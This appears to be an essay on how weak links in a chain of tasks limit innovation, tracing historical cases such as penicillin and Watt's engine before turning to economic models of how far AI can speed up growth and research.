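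Edison's system was weak over long distances because it delivered power at a low voltage. This requires a large current, and the heat lost in a wire rises with the square of the current. Thicker copper wires would reduce the loss, but copper was expensive. A three-wire layout reduced the cost without solving the problem. Alternating current solved it, because transformers can raise the voltage for transmission and lower it again near the customer. As engineers raised voltages further, power began to leak between the lines. Three engineers, at Westinghouse, General Electric and Cornell, solved this problem, the one that Hughes first described as a reverse salient in 1976.

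Edison's engineers never fully repaired the weak link in their system, and their rivals built another system without that weakness. Hughes later distinguished "conservative" inventions, which improve an existing system, from "radical" ones, which start a new one. Rosenberg gives an older example of a part that people abandoned instead of repairing. As firearms improved, armourers made heavier armour, until a suit made for the duc de Guise in 1588 weighed more than 100 pounds. By the mid-1600s, infantrymen commonly wore nothing tougher than a leather jerkin.

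A part can also become a weak link without getting worse. Magnetic compasses worked well on wooden sailing ships. When shipbuilders switched to iron hulls and electric motors, the new magnetic fields disturbed the compass, and longer-range guns made each error in direction more serious. Several inventors, including Elmer Sperry, worked on the problem, and by the eve of the First World War they had introduced the gyrocompass, which magnetic fields do not affect. Hughes drew from this case a general model in which improving some components disrupts others, which gives inventors their next problems.

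### Penicillin, 1928 to 1945

In 1928 Alexander Fleming noticed that a mould had killed the bacteria around it on a culture plate. The journal article *Alexander Fleming* explains that this observation was lucky, because an unusual cool spell gave the mould time to develop, and its secretion reached the bacteria while they were still dividing and therefore vulnerable.

Fleming published his discovery of penicillin in 1929, but the difficulty of purifying it held up progress for a decade. Penicillin was unstable and hard to separate from the mould, which raised serious doubts about its use as a drug, according to *Brief Overview of Approaches and Challenges in New Antibiotic Development*. Few people tried to purify it. Howard Florey's group at Oxford took up the problem in 1939 and within about a year had enough penicillin to test on animals. On 25 May 1940 they gave eight mice a lethal dose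 of bacteria and treated four of them with penicillin. By the next morning, only the four treated mice were alive.

A shortage of penicillin soon limited testing on people. In February 1941 the Oxford group treated Albert Alexander, a policeman with a severe infection. He improved for several days, but the supply ran out, even though the doctors recovered penicillin from his urine and reused it. He died in March. Production, which would normally come after testing, was now the weak link.

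In June 1941 Florey and a colleague, Norman Heatley, took the mould to the United States and sought help from a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, which improved production in several ways. *The Discovery of Penicillin* recounts that Andrew Moyer suggested growing the mould in corn steep liquor, a waste product of starch-making, which greatly increased the yield. Only one other strain in a collection of 1,000 made penicillin, but a mouldy cantaloupe from a local market supplied a strain that made six times as much as Fleming's. Growing the mould throughout deep vats, instead of only on the surface of a liquid, increased output again.

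Time's *Penicillin Production* reported that American plants made 100 billion units of penicillin in May 1944, 250 times as much as a year earlier. HistoryNet gives annual output as 21 billion units in 1943, 1,633 billion in 1944 and 7,052 billion in 1945, though MIT Technology Review puts the 1945 total at just over 6,800 billion. The Agricultural Research Service's *Penicillin Opening the Era of Antibiotics* reports that the price of a dose fell from $20 in July 1943 to $0.55. A strain six times as productive could not have raised output 250-fold by itself. Much of the increase came from new plants, and the National Library of Medicine's *Making Yellow Magic* counts more than twenty American companies in the effort.

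Production grew this fast partly because much of the necessary skill already existed. Companies were growing moulds in large vats to make acids for food, as *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History* points out, and Pfizer had made citric acid this way since 1919. The war also gave penicillin unusual priority for money and equipment. By the end of 1943, it was the War Department's second-highest production priority, after the atomic bomb, according to Bonello.

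### Watt's steam engine, 1765 to 1776

Thomas Newcomen's engines, in use since 1712, filled a cylinder with steam and then sprayed in cold water. The steam condensed, leaving a partial vacuum, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. But the water also cooled the cylinder, and reheating it used up much of the next charge of steam. In 1765 James Watt thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel, which would let the cylinder stay hot.

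Watt patented the idea in 1769 but could not yet build a good full-sized engine. The piston had to fit its cylinder closely. Newcomen's engines worked despite a poor fit because a layer of water on top of the piston sealed the gap, but in Watt's engine that water would have cooled the cylinder. According to a description Rosenberg quotes, Watt's first cylinder was tin, hammered into shape against a block of hard wood, and he packed the gaps with felt, paper and oiled rags.

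The solution came from gunmaking. John Wilkinson patented a method of boring cannon in 1774, and the next year he used a related machine to bore cylinders for Watt. Matthew Boulton, Watt's business partner, reported that a cylinder 50 inches across was not off by more than the thickness of an old shilling at any point. The first commercial engines started work in 1776, eleven years after Watt's idea. According to Rosenberg, the engine became commercially practical with Wilkinson's machine.

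Accurate boring was necessary, but the lack of it does not explain all eleven years. Watt was also short of money and spent much of the period surveying canals for a living. An earlier backer, John Roebuck, went bankrupt in 1773, and Boulton took over his share of the patent. Even if Wilkinson's mill had existed in 1765, Watt would have needed someone to pay for the engine.

### Hindsight and repair

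Rosenberg conceded at the start of the 1969 paper that historical examples "by themselves prove nothing". One reason is that historians choose their cases knowing how they ended. Kline and Rosenberg note that the overwhelming majority of inventions in the US Patent Office never reached the market. Some may have been good ideas that failed because a later stage was missing, which would support the chain view, and others were surely bad ideas. Historians can't distinguish the two by studying only successes. Every finished project also has a step that was completed last, and that step will look like the bottleneck afterwards even if the others were nearly as difficult.

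The definition of a reverse salient adds to this problem. Shields proposes that a lagging part should count as a reverse salient only if people have identified it clearly enough to attract someone able to fix it. That rule excludes weak links that nobody noticed, so histories of reverse salients will make it seem that people usually find the weak part and work on it.

Still, lagging parts often attract effort, which is a serious objection to treating any weak link as a permanent limit. Repair times vary widely. American industry removed the main limit on penicillin production in about three years, and machine builders adapted to high-speed steel in about a decade. In textiles, however, Kay patented the flying shuttle in 1733, the spinning jenny came about thirty years later, and Cartwright did not patent a power loom until 1785. A thirty-year imbalance matters a great deal to the people living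 through it, even if it looks brief in a history of the Industrial Revolution.

People repaired weak links quickly when they could see the problem and had the skills and money to work on it. Rosenberg suggests that imbalances prompted less invention in farming because farmers saw the problems but lacked the training to solve them. Many of those problems had to wait for agricultural colleges and for specialists in fields such as genetics and soil chemistry. Several of the quick repairs used a tool from another industry, which was gunmaking for Watt and food production for the penicillin makers. A weak link that no other industry has dealt with may take much longer to repair.

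Sometimes people understand a weak link but lack the authority to fix it. Early in the twentieth century, Greater London had 65 electrical utilities, 70 generating stations and 10 different frequencies, while Chicago had a single, cheaper system. Thomas Hughes blamed a series of laws, beginning in 1882, that protected local governments' control over supply, and found nothing wrong with British science or equipment. Britain's electrical engineers complained about the local boundaries but could not change them. London's industry suffered as a result, while Chicago's grew rapidly, according to Understanding Society's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020).

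Another objection is that some inventions were useful before anyone understood them. Inventors built and improved the bicycle without a theory of its stability. Watt's engine was in use decades before physicists developed thermodynamics. *What's in a Name?* notes that doctors were treating soldiers with penicillin in 1943, two years before X-ray crystallography revealed its structure. These cases count strongly against the linear model, in which understanding comes first. They count less against the broader chain view, because a chain need not include theory. But if historians can decide afterwards which stages were necessary, the chain view becomes very hard to refute.

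Counting results at each stage across many firms avoids some of these problems. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes one such study by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who used more than four decades of data on American firms. They examined separately how research spending leads to new ideas and how ideas lead to firm growth. Neither step had become harder. Growth had still slowed, because of trends that affected all firms whether or not they had new ideas. A historian therefore cannot infer from slower growth alone that the link between research and sales has weakened.

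The histories are much better evidence that one stage can hold up another than of how much it does. The Oxford doctors ran out of penicillin while it was helping their patient, and faster work on hypotheses would not have produced any more. The size of the effect depends partly on what one measures. About sixteen years passed between Fleming's observation and a supply large enough for the Allied armies. Instant mass production after the mouse experiment would have saved about four of those years, whereas a group like Florey's, starting in 1929 and working as quickly, might have saved ten. Neglect therefore caused the longest delay, although production was the largest limit on the number of doses. Penicillin alone can't give the elasticity of substitution, σ, between the stages, because estimating it requires many cases in which the stages improved by different amounts.

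## The case that weak links will slow growth from AI

The economist Charles Jones has tried to estimate how much weak links hold back a whole economy. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electric light, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet all arrived in that time without changing the long-run rate. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) repeats Jones's point that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive.

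In an interview published by McDowell (2026), Jones offers two explanations. The first, which Jones calls a hypothesis, is that each great technology eventually runs out of easy improvements, so growth would have slowed without the next one. The second is that computers improved some tasks enormously and left others almost untouched. The case for slow growth from AI rests mainly on the second.

### From electric power to artificial intelligence

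Jones's 2011 paper on intermediate goods was about poor countries. Firms sell much of their output to other firms, so trouble in one industry spreads. If theft or old equipment makes electricity expensive, banks and builders produce less. The next dam is then harder to finance and build, and electricity stays scarce. Intermediate goods make up about half the value of what firms produce, so a 1% rise in productivity everywhere raises output by about 2%: 1% directly, 0.5% because inputs are cheaper, 0.25% because the inputs to those inputs are cheaper, and so on. When industries depend closely on one another, a government can repair one weak link and see little benefit until it repairs the rest.

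Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied similar reasoning to AI in a 2019 book chapter. They treated AI as the latest form of automation and asked how to reconcile it with the steady growth of the past. In their model, machines gradually take over more production tasks. Capital's share of income rises when machines take over a task, and falls as the things machines make become plentiful and cheap. If the two effects balance, automation can continue for a very long time without changing the growth rate or capital's share. But if AI took over every task in making both goods and ideas, growth could explode.

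Short of that point, growth suffers from Baumol's cost disease, which William Baumol described in the 1960s. A string quartet takes as many players and minutes to perform as it did in Beethoven's time. Musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, so concerts become more expensive relative to factory goods. If people can't easily replace one with the other, they spend a growing share of their income on whatever has the slowest productivity growth. Suppose the economy has two sectors with equal shares of spending, and productivity rises by 5% a year in one and 0.5% in the other. Overall growth is then 2.75%. Once the fast-growing sector's goods have become so cheap that they take only a tenth of spending, overall growth is 0.95%, although productivity in each sector is rising as fast as before.

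### Replacing people with machines that keep improving

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure these effects. Their paper is a working draft, and its numbers have changed between versions. In the version of 29 March 2026, output depends on a fixed set of tasks with an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 0.3, so more of one task does little to make up for a shortage of another. Within a task, people and machines are perfect substitutes, and the firm uses whichever is cheaper. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 because of earlier estimates of how easily firms replace labour with capital, and because computers' share of income has fallen since 2000.

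Jones and Tonetti keep the set of tasks fixed, even though nobody repaired computers in 1850, and treat inventions as new procedures for old tasks. Farmers, for example, have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Adding new tasks would complicate the model, and when every task is essential, a new one could easily reduce output.

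Automation in this model means that a firm replaces workers with machines for a task. Suppose workers do the task for $100 and machines would do it for $104, but the machines' cost falls by 4% a year. After a year the two costs are about equal, so the firm switches and saves nothing. Ten years later, the machines do the task for about $66. Workers would still cost about $95 if their wages had stayed the same and they had become 0.5% better at the task each year. The switch therefore adds nothing at first, but the task improves much faster afterward.

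So the share of growth that comes from automation depends on how much of the later improvement one counts. Jones and Tonetti compare this to asking how much growth comes from new companies. Apple contributed very little in its first year and a lot afterwards. An economist could credit that later growth either to Apple's founding or to an established firm.

The zero gain also depends on machines becoming cheaper gradually. If a machine that can do the task for $30 appears overnight, the firm saves $70 at once. This may better describe some uses of AI, such as when a language model suddenly becomes good enough to write a program that a firm would otherwise pay someone for.

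### Freezing automation in 1950

Jones and Tonetti use the model to divide growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of combined labour and capital, into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's cost share × (machines' rate of improvement − people's)

The baseline includes people getting better at their tasks and anything unrelated to automation, such as better allocation of resources. In American private business, TFP grew by 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023, and capital's cost share averaged 35%. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Multiplying this by 35% gives about 1.3 points, slightly more than total TFP growth, so the baseline is about −0.1 points a year.

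The estimate of 3.6 comes from an indirect argument. Labour-augmenting productivity, a measure of how effectively the economy uses its workers, grew by 2.3% a year. Some of this growth came from automation itself, because when machines take over a task, the same workforce can concentrate on fewer tasks and do more of each. In the model, this effect equals the automation rate divided by 1 − σ. If machines take over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, it comes to 1.7/0.7, or about 2.4 points. That leaves nothing for people improving at particular tasks, and machines must account for the rest of TFP growth. (The official figures have already removed the effect of better education.)

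The argument holds only if the tasks firms automate use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to do well at things people find hard, such as chess, and badly at things people find easy, such as walking and handling objects.

They then estimate that TFP growth would have been 87% lower if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. The tasks that machines already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing by 2023, instead of the actual 42%, and further improvements in those tasks would soon have added little to growth. Stopping new automation in 1987 would have removed at least 57% of later TFP growth in the motor industry, 50% in retail and 20% in computer manufacturing. In this account, most growth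 came from giving machines new tasks.

The reliability of the 87% figure depends heavily on the automation rate, which Jones and Tonetti obtained from ChatGPT. They had its Deep Research tool list at least 100 essential tasks for each sector, then estimate how far firms had automated each one at roughly ten-year intervals. By this count, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times to find its margin of error.

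| Assumption | Baseline growth, at most (% a year) | Machines' lead over people, at least (points a year) | TFP growth lost by freezing automation in 1950, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 | −0.1 | 3.6 | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | −0.9 | 6.2 | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, automation rate halved | 1.1 | 0.1 | none given |

(A loss of 134% means that TFP would have fallen.)

The choice of σ changes the size of the result but not its direction. The automation rate is a more serious problem. If ChatGPT overstated it by a factor of two, machines may have improved only 0.1 points a year faster than people, and the baseline could explain nearly all TFP growth. Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the freeze in that case, but with such a small lead, the guaranteed loss would be close to zero. The estimates have also changed. Machines' lead was at least 5 points in Jones and Tonetti's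 January draft. According to Balsinde's summary in *Past Automation and Future*, they attributed "around half" of past growth to automation in a February talk. The 87% is therefore best read as the result of one plausible set of assumptions.

### The ceiling when some tasks become free

Jones and Tonetti also consider an extreme case, in which AI becomes infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes. The largest possible gain, or ceiling, follows from the CES formula. Let X₁ be the output of the tasks that AI perfects and X₀ the output of all the others, with weights a₁ and a₀. With θ = (σ − 1)/σ, total output Y satisfies

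Y^θ = a₀·X₀^θ + a₁·X₁^θ

In competitive markets, a group's share of total cost equals its share of the right-hand side. If the tasks that AI perfects have a cost share of s, then a₁·X₁^θ equals s·Y^θ, and a₀·X₀^θ equals (1 − s)·Y^θ. Now let X₁ grow without limit. Because θ is negative, X₁^θ shrinks to zero, and only (1 − s)·Y^θ remains. Raising this to the power 1/θ gives the new level of output, Y′, and dividing by the old level gives

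Y′/Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The formula needs only σ and a cost share, which statisticians can often measure. Aghion and colleagues had stated a similar limit in terms of the fraction of tasks that machines perform, which is much harder to observe.

Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. With σ = 0.3, an infinite amount of everything software does would raise output by only 0.9%. In talks, Jones gives the gain as 2%, which corresponds to σ = ½. About two-thirds of GDP goes to labour, and if half of that pays for cognitive work that someone could do remotely on a computer, such work makes up a third of GDP. Perfecting all of it would raise output by about 19%, which Jones and Tonetti give as 18%. Perfecting 95% of all tasks would multiply output by about 3.6.

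| Cost share of the perfected tasks | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One-third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| One-half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

(Each entry is output after the change as a multiple of output before it.)

The choice of σ makes little practical difference for software, but for cognitive work output rises by 19% when σ is 0.3 and more than triples when σ is 0.75. Anyone who finds the 19% figure implausibly small may be imagining an economy with a higher σ. The published version of Charles Jones's essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* assumes that cognitive labour accounts for half of all inputs, according to Conversable Economist, and still arrives at a gain of 19%, which matches σ = 0.2.

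A gain of 19% is also larger than it sounds, since over 20 years it would add almost 0.9 percentage points a year to growth. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 points a year to TFP growth over the next decade, and a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel that raises this to 0.7. GDP may also miss some of the most valuable results. Conversable Economist suggests that better health from AI-based research could matter more to people than faster growth.

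The figure for 95% of tasks needs more caution, because it assumes that the remaining 5% account for 5% of costs. Weak links usually account for a larger share. In Jones and Tonetti's data for 2023, people did 19% of the tasks in private business and received 58% of the income. If the last 5% of tasks took 20% of spending, perfecting the other 95% would only double output.

The formula errs in the other direction by assuming that workers and equipment stay where they are, which in effect leaves cognitive workers idle once their work is free. If all these workers and their equipment could move to the remaining tasks and be equally useful there, the exponent would rise from σ/(1 − σ) to 1/(1 − σ), and the gain would be 78% instead of 19%. The larger figure is too optimistic, since few accountants could quickly become good electricians. But the ceiling applies to an economy with fixed inputs,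 and one with time to adjust could exceed it.

### Simulating the next century

AI may also raise the ceiling over time by taking over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti therefore simulate an economy in which new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. Research uses the same goods as everything else in the model, so automating production also automates research. Charles Jones calls this feedback a flywheel. The model also assumes that ideas get harder to find, which slows the feedback. Research spending has to grow three times as fast as the stock of ideas to keep that stock growing at a steady rate.

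If machines throughout the economy keep improving as they have in private business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to only about 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. (Jones's slides from May 2026 give 15%.) For about 75 years, it makes no visible difference whether machines will eventually do everything or 3% of tasks will always need people. Those tasks might include teaching a kindergarten class or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

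After that, growth explodes if machines eventually do every task. If some tasks always need people, growth falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve, and the economy permanently has Baumol's disease. In their central case, the share of human tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and growth very slowly approaches 19% a year. So even the simulation in which AI only continues past trends does not imply that growth will stay near 2% forever.

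The 19% is extremely sensitive to a number, Φ, that measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. When Φ is below 1, long-run growth is

g = Φ·n/(1 − Φ)

where n is population growth, here 1% a year. Jones and Tonetti's estimate of Φ is 0.95, which gives 19%. A value of 0.90 would give 9%, and anything above 1 would make growth explode. Nobody can measure Φ precisely enough to choose between these outcomes, and the slow start is a more useful result than the eventual growth rate.

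The other simulation treats the whole economy like the computer industry, where machines improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The slides from May 2026 raise the 2040 figure to 13%. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that the newer version of the paper also lowers σ to 0.2. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because they think general-purpose robots will arrive sooner.

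Once income becomes infinite, the model no longer describes a possible economy. In the interview McDowell published, Charles Jones said that people are always the weak links in the current model, but that land and natural resources could be weak links too. The fast simulation also starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual American rate, so its dates are not forecasts based on the current economy. Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes and expect something in between.

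Both March simulations use σ = 0.3, yet one produces slightly faster growth by 2075 and the other can produce an explosion around 2060. Weak links delay the explosion, which takes about 40 years even when every industry improves like computers. But weak links alone can't justify a forecast of 2.5% growth, which also requires machines to keep improving, and taking over tasks, at about their past pace.

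### Damage to a single link

Weak links may delay the benefits of AI without delaying the harm. Charles Jones points out that damaging one link in a chain can do great harm, while strengthening one may achieve little. In the CES formula with σ = 0.3, perfecting tasks with a cost share of 2% raises output by 0.9%. Cutting those tasks' output by 90% would reduce total output by about half if people found no other way to do them. In practice, people would look for substitutes and repair the damage, so the loss would depend on how long that took.

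Jones worries that someone could use an AI with superhuman programming skills to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Such an attacker needs only one vulnerable target. AI has to take over most of the tasks the economy depends on, including many that involve physical work, before it raises growth substantially, so the dangerous ability could arrive decades before the large economic gains.

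Jones argues for using those decades to prepare, and for spending much more on safety. US agencies commonly value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person. If the risk is spread over 20 years, this would justify spending about 5% of GDP annually. Jones notes that the calculation ignores how effective the spending would be, but considers spending about $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of US GDP, easy to justify.

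## How far automating part of research can speed up the whole

Forecasts of growth from AI depend heavily on how much AI can speed up research, which has weak links of its own. In the October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter": millions of copies of an AI model, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and able to work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. To consider how much such a country could achieve, he proposed thinking about "the marginal returns to intelligence." In economics, the marginal return to an input is what one more unit of it adds, which can be almost nothing if something else is scarce. An air force that is short of planes, for example, gains little from more pilots.

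Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace" lists five things that might limit progress. Experiments on cells and animals take time, however clever the experimenter. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where accelerators have produced too few results to choose between the many theories. Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict, laws and habits change slowly, and the laws of physics are fixed. Amodei still guessed that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five or ten.

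Benjamin Jones quotes Amodei's question at the start of his 2025 paper on AI in research and builds a model for answering it with numbers.

### A fixed budget spread over many tasks

Jones considers a laboratory, or a whole field, that has a fixed budget and one outcome to improve, such as survival from a particular cancer. The work consists of many tasks. People can do all of them, and machines can do a share γ. "Machines" here include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. If Z measures the outcome, its rate of improvement is

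Ż = ζ · Z^φ · (∫ r(j)^θ dj)^(1/θ), with θ below 0

Here r(j) is the output of task j. The bracketed expression, with its exponent, is the power mean of all the tasks' outputs, and θ is the bottleneck parameter. The constant ζ sets the scale, and φ measures whether research gets easier or harder as knowledge accumulates.

The laboratory uses a machine for a task only if the machine produces at least as much per dollar as a person. It then divides its budget so that the last dollar spent on each task adds the same amount of progress. Because a neglected task holds back all the others, expensive tasks get more money than cheap ones. With θ = −1, a task that costs four times as much per unit of output gets twice as much money.

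In most of the examples θ is −1, which gives the harmonic mean and is close to what Jones and a colleague estimated from data on research teams. Wages make up about two-thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries, according to official figures, and machines and everything else make up the rest. Jones also assumes that machines already do half of the tasks. These numbers imply that machines produce four times as much per dollar as people would at the same tasks.

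### Better machines at the same tasks

A small improvement in machines speeds up research in proportion to their share of the budget. If a laboratory spends a third of its budget on machines, making them 1% better at what they already do raises the rate of progress by a third of 1%. As machines improve, the laboratory needs to spend a smaller share of its budget on them, so each further 1% improvement speeds up research by less.

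For larger improvements, the gain depends on the machines' share of the budget, s, and on θ. If machines become λ times as good, progress speeds up by a factor of

η = (1 − s·(1 − λ^(−b)))^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

When θ is −1, b is ½. Machines ten times as good then speed up progress by a factor of 1.68, and machines 100 times as good by a factor of 2.04. With infinitely good machines the factor is 2.25, so the first tenfold improvement gives more than half of the possible gain.

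This limit follows a simple rule. Let u be the share of the original budget that paid for tasks AI has not perfected. The most that progress can speed up is

(1/u)^(1/b), which is 1/u² when θ = −1

In the example, people's tasks took two-thirds of the budget, and 1/(2/3)² is 2.25.

That is probably too generous to AI, because much of the other third pays for buildings, materials and equipment, such as telescopes, that a cleverer computer can't replace. Jones therefore also considers an AI that covers only half of the non-labour tasks. Those tasks make up a sixth of the budget, so even an AI with infinite skill at them would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.44, because the other five-sixths would be unchanged.

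### Taking over tasks from people

AI can also take over tasks that people do now. This achieves nothing if the machines are only just worth using, since a laboratory that replaces a person with an equally expensive machine saves no money. Even at the fourfold advantage in the example, machines that took over every remaining human task would speed up progress by a factor of 2.25. (It is a coincidence of the starting numbers that this matches the earlier limit.)

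Much larger gains are possible when AI takes over more tasks and also gets better at them. Let ρ be the share of today's human tasks that people still do. Progress then speeds up by a factor of

ϑ = (λ^(−b) · s · (1 − ρ(1 − γ))/γ + ρ(1 − s))^(−1/b)

The first term in the brackets is the drag from tasks that machines do, and it shrinks towards zero as machines improve. The second is the drag from tasks that people still do, which only further automation can reduce. The table uses this formula with the same starting numbers.

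| Share of human tasks AI takes over | Machines as good as now | 10 times as good | 100 times as good | Infinitely good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| All | 2.25 | 22.5 | 225 | no limit |

(Each entry is the rate of progress as a multiple of today's.)

Jones asks what it would take to speed up progress tenfold. A tenfold speedup is a common definition of "transformative" AI, because the Industrial Revolution raised economic growth to about 10 to 20 times its rate before 1700. If AI automates half of human tasks, progress can speed up at most ninefold, so a tenfold gain requires automating about 53%. If AI automates 60%, machines must also become about 100 times as good to reach a tenfold gain, while at 80% they need to become only about ten times as good.

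The threshold of about half depends on θ. AI would need to take over only about 30% of human tasks to make a tenfold gain possible if θ = −½, and about 68% if θ = −2.

Jones concludes that the breadth of tasks AI can do is likely to matter much more than exceptional skill at a few of them. This is clearly right for very large gains, since the last column of the table is the upper limit however good the machines are, but it is less clear for modest gains. Automating half of people's tasks with machines no better than today's speeds up progress by a factor of 1.44, while making machines ten times as good at the tasks they already do speeds it up by 1.68. Even after AI takes over 90% of human tasks, machines 100 times as good as today's would speed up progress by a factor of only 59, far below the limit of 225.

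For AI research itself, the tighter limits may be AI's skill and the computing it needs. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models an AI company with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed stock of computers. Automating more tasks spreads the computers more thinly, so it can't keep research accelerating unless each computer also does more work. Efficiency alone can't sustain the acceleration either, because the tasks that people still do eventually limit the pace of research.

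Tadepalli then estimates how strongly each kind of progress has responded to research effort. Both measures must exceed 1 for the acceleration to sustain itself. The central estimate is 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. Both are very uncertain. In simulations that allow for this, the acceleration sustains itself 49% of the time, and efficiency is the lower measure 80% of the time. The model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which could also be a bottleneck.

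### Mathematics, drug development and particle physics

The share of tasks that AI can do varies greatly between fields. In pure mathematics and software design, nearly all the work is thinking, so Jones expects that a superintelligent AI could speed up progress enormously. In drug development and particle physics, much of the work is experimental, and the same AI might speed up progress only modestly. With θ = −1, the limit would be 400 if AI perfected tasks worth 95% of a field's budget, and about 2 if it perfected tasks worth 30%.

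A machine can be very good at a task that is central to a field without transforming the field. In a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, *AI in Research & Development* (2026), Jones points out that statistical software can run a regression on a million observations in seconds, while the same calculation by hand would take a lifetime. Analysing data is a large part of what economists do, yet economics does not seem to be advancing ten times as fast as before. Jones admits that this is hard to measure, but argues that bottlenecks limit the overall gain, however fast one step becomes. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is a similar case, because predicting a protein's shape is only an early step in designing a drug.

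This evidence for strong bottlenecks is suggestive at best. If θ were zero, the possible speedup would have no finite limit, but making a task a billion times as productive would speed up progress by a factor of only 2.8 if that task took 5% of the budget. Economics could therefore have adopted computers without a visible explosion in progress even if its bottlenecks were much weaker than Jones thinks.

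Fields may also differ in how quickly they can check results. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that how much each discipline speeds up will depend on how well it can remove bottlenecks in validation, and proposes selling experiments as a service that AI systems can order. Even theoretical work has limits, since someone has to pay for the computing.

Benjamin Jones's numbers imply that research can't speed up tenfold if more than half of human research tasks can't move onto a computer. Amodei expects roughly that acceleration in biology, but from a "virtual biologist" that does nearly everything biologists do, including running experiments through robots or by instructing people. So the two may disagree less about bottlenecks than about how many tasks AI will take over. An AI that instructs a technician automates the planning of an experiment, but the technician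 still has to pipette. Amodei also expects limits to loosen over time, for instance if AI designs tests on cells that replace slower ones on animals.

### Why another formula gives 1.5

Jones and Tonetti's ceiling for the economy gives a smaller gain than Benjamin Jones's model for what looks like the same case. With s = 1/3 and σ = ½ (equivalent to θ = −1), perfecting the machines' tasks raises output by a factor of 1.5 under Jones and Tonetti's ceiling and 2.25 in Benjamin Jones's model. The results differ because the two calculations treat the money previously spent on machines differently.

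Suppose a laboratory spends $60 million on people and $30 million on machines, and the machines become infinitely good. If it keeps the same staff, people produce as much as before, but the machines' tasks no longer limit progress, which speeds up by a factor of 1.5. The laboratory now needs almost no machines, so it can spend the other $30 million on people. This raises its spending on human tasks from $60 million to $90 million and their output by half. Since those tasks are now the only limit, progress speeds up by another factor of 1.5, for a total speedup of 2.25 times.

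In general, the two ceilings are

Fixed inputs: (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Fixed budget: (1/(1 − s))^(1/(1 − σ))

The speedup is always larger by a factor of 1/(1 − s) when a laboratory can move money from the tasks it has perfected to the remaining ones, where s is the share of spending that went to the perfected tasks. This is because spending on the remaining tasks can grow by that factor. Under the minimum rule, perfecting some tasks with fixed inputs would gain nothing, but a laboratory that had spent a third of its budget on those tasks could speed up by half by moving that money to the others.

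The larger ceiling applies only if the laboratory can hire at the going wage. Jones holds wages and machine prices fixed because research is only about 3% of the economy. That is reasonable for one laboratory, and perhaps for all of research over several decades. But if every virology laboratory tried to hire 50% more virologists next year, they would mostly bid up virologists' pay, since training a virologist takes years. If the number of virologists didn't change, the gain would stay at 1.5.

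Moving people is easier when AI takes over their tasks, because the laboratory already employs them. If AI perfects a quarter of human tasks, the same researchers can concentrate on the other three-quarters. Even with no new hiring, the limit would be 2.7 instead of 4, and with 90% of tasks automated it would be 150 instead of 225. Tadepalli also lets researchers move between tasks, and the limit has the same exponent, 1/(1 − σ), as the fixed-budget formula. This again assumes that people are equally useful at the remaining tasks.

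### How long the faster pace lasts

All these multiples apply at the moment when AI improves. Growth after that depends on φ. If φ is below 1, the growth rate of the outcome falls as knowledge accumulates, unless research effort grows enough to offset this. Jones cites evidence that φ is below 1 for both the economy as a whole and Moore's law, the steady increase in the number of transistors on a chip. For outcomes like these, a single burst of AI progress will raise growth more at first than later.

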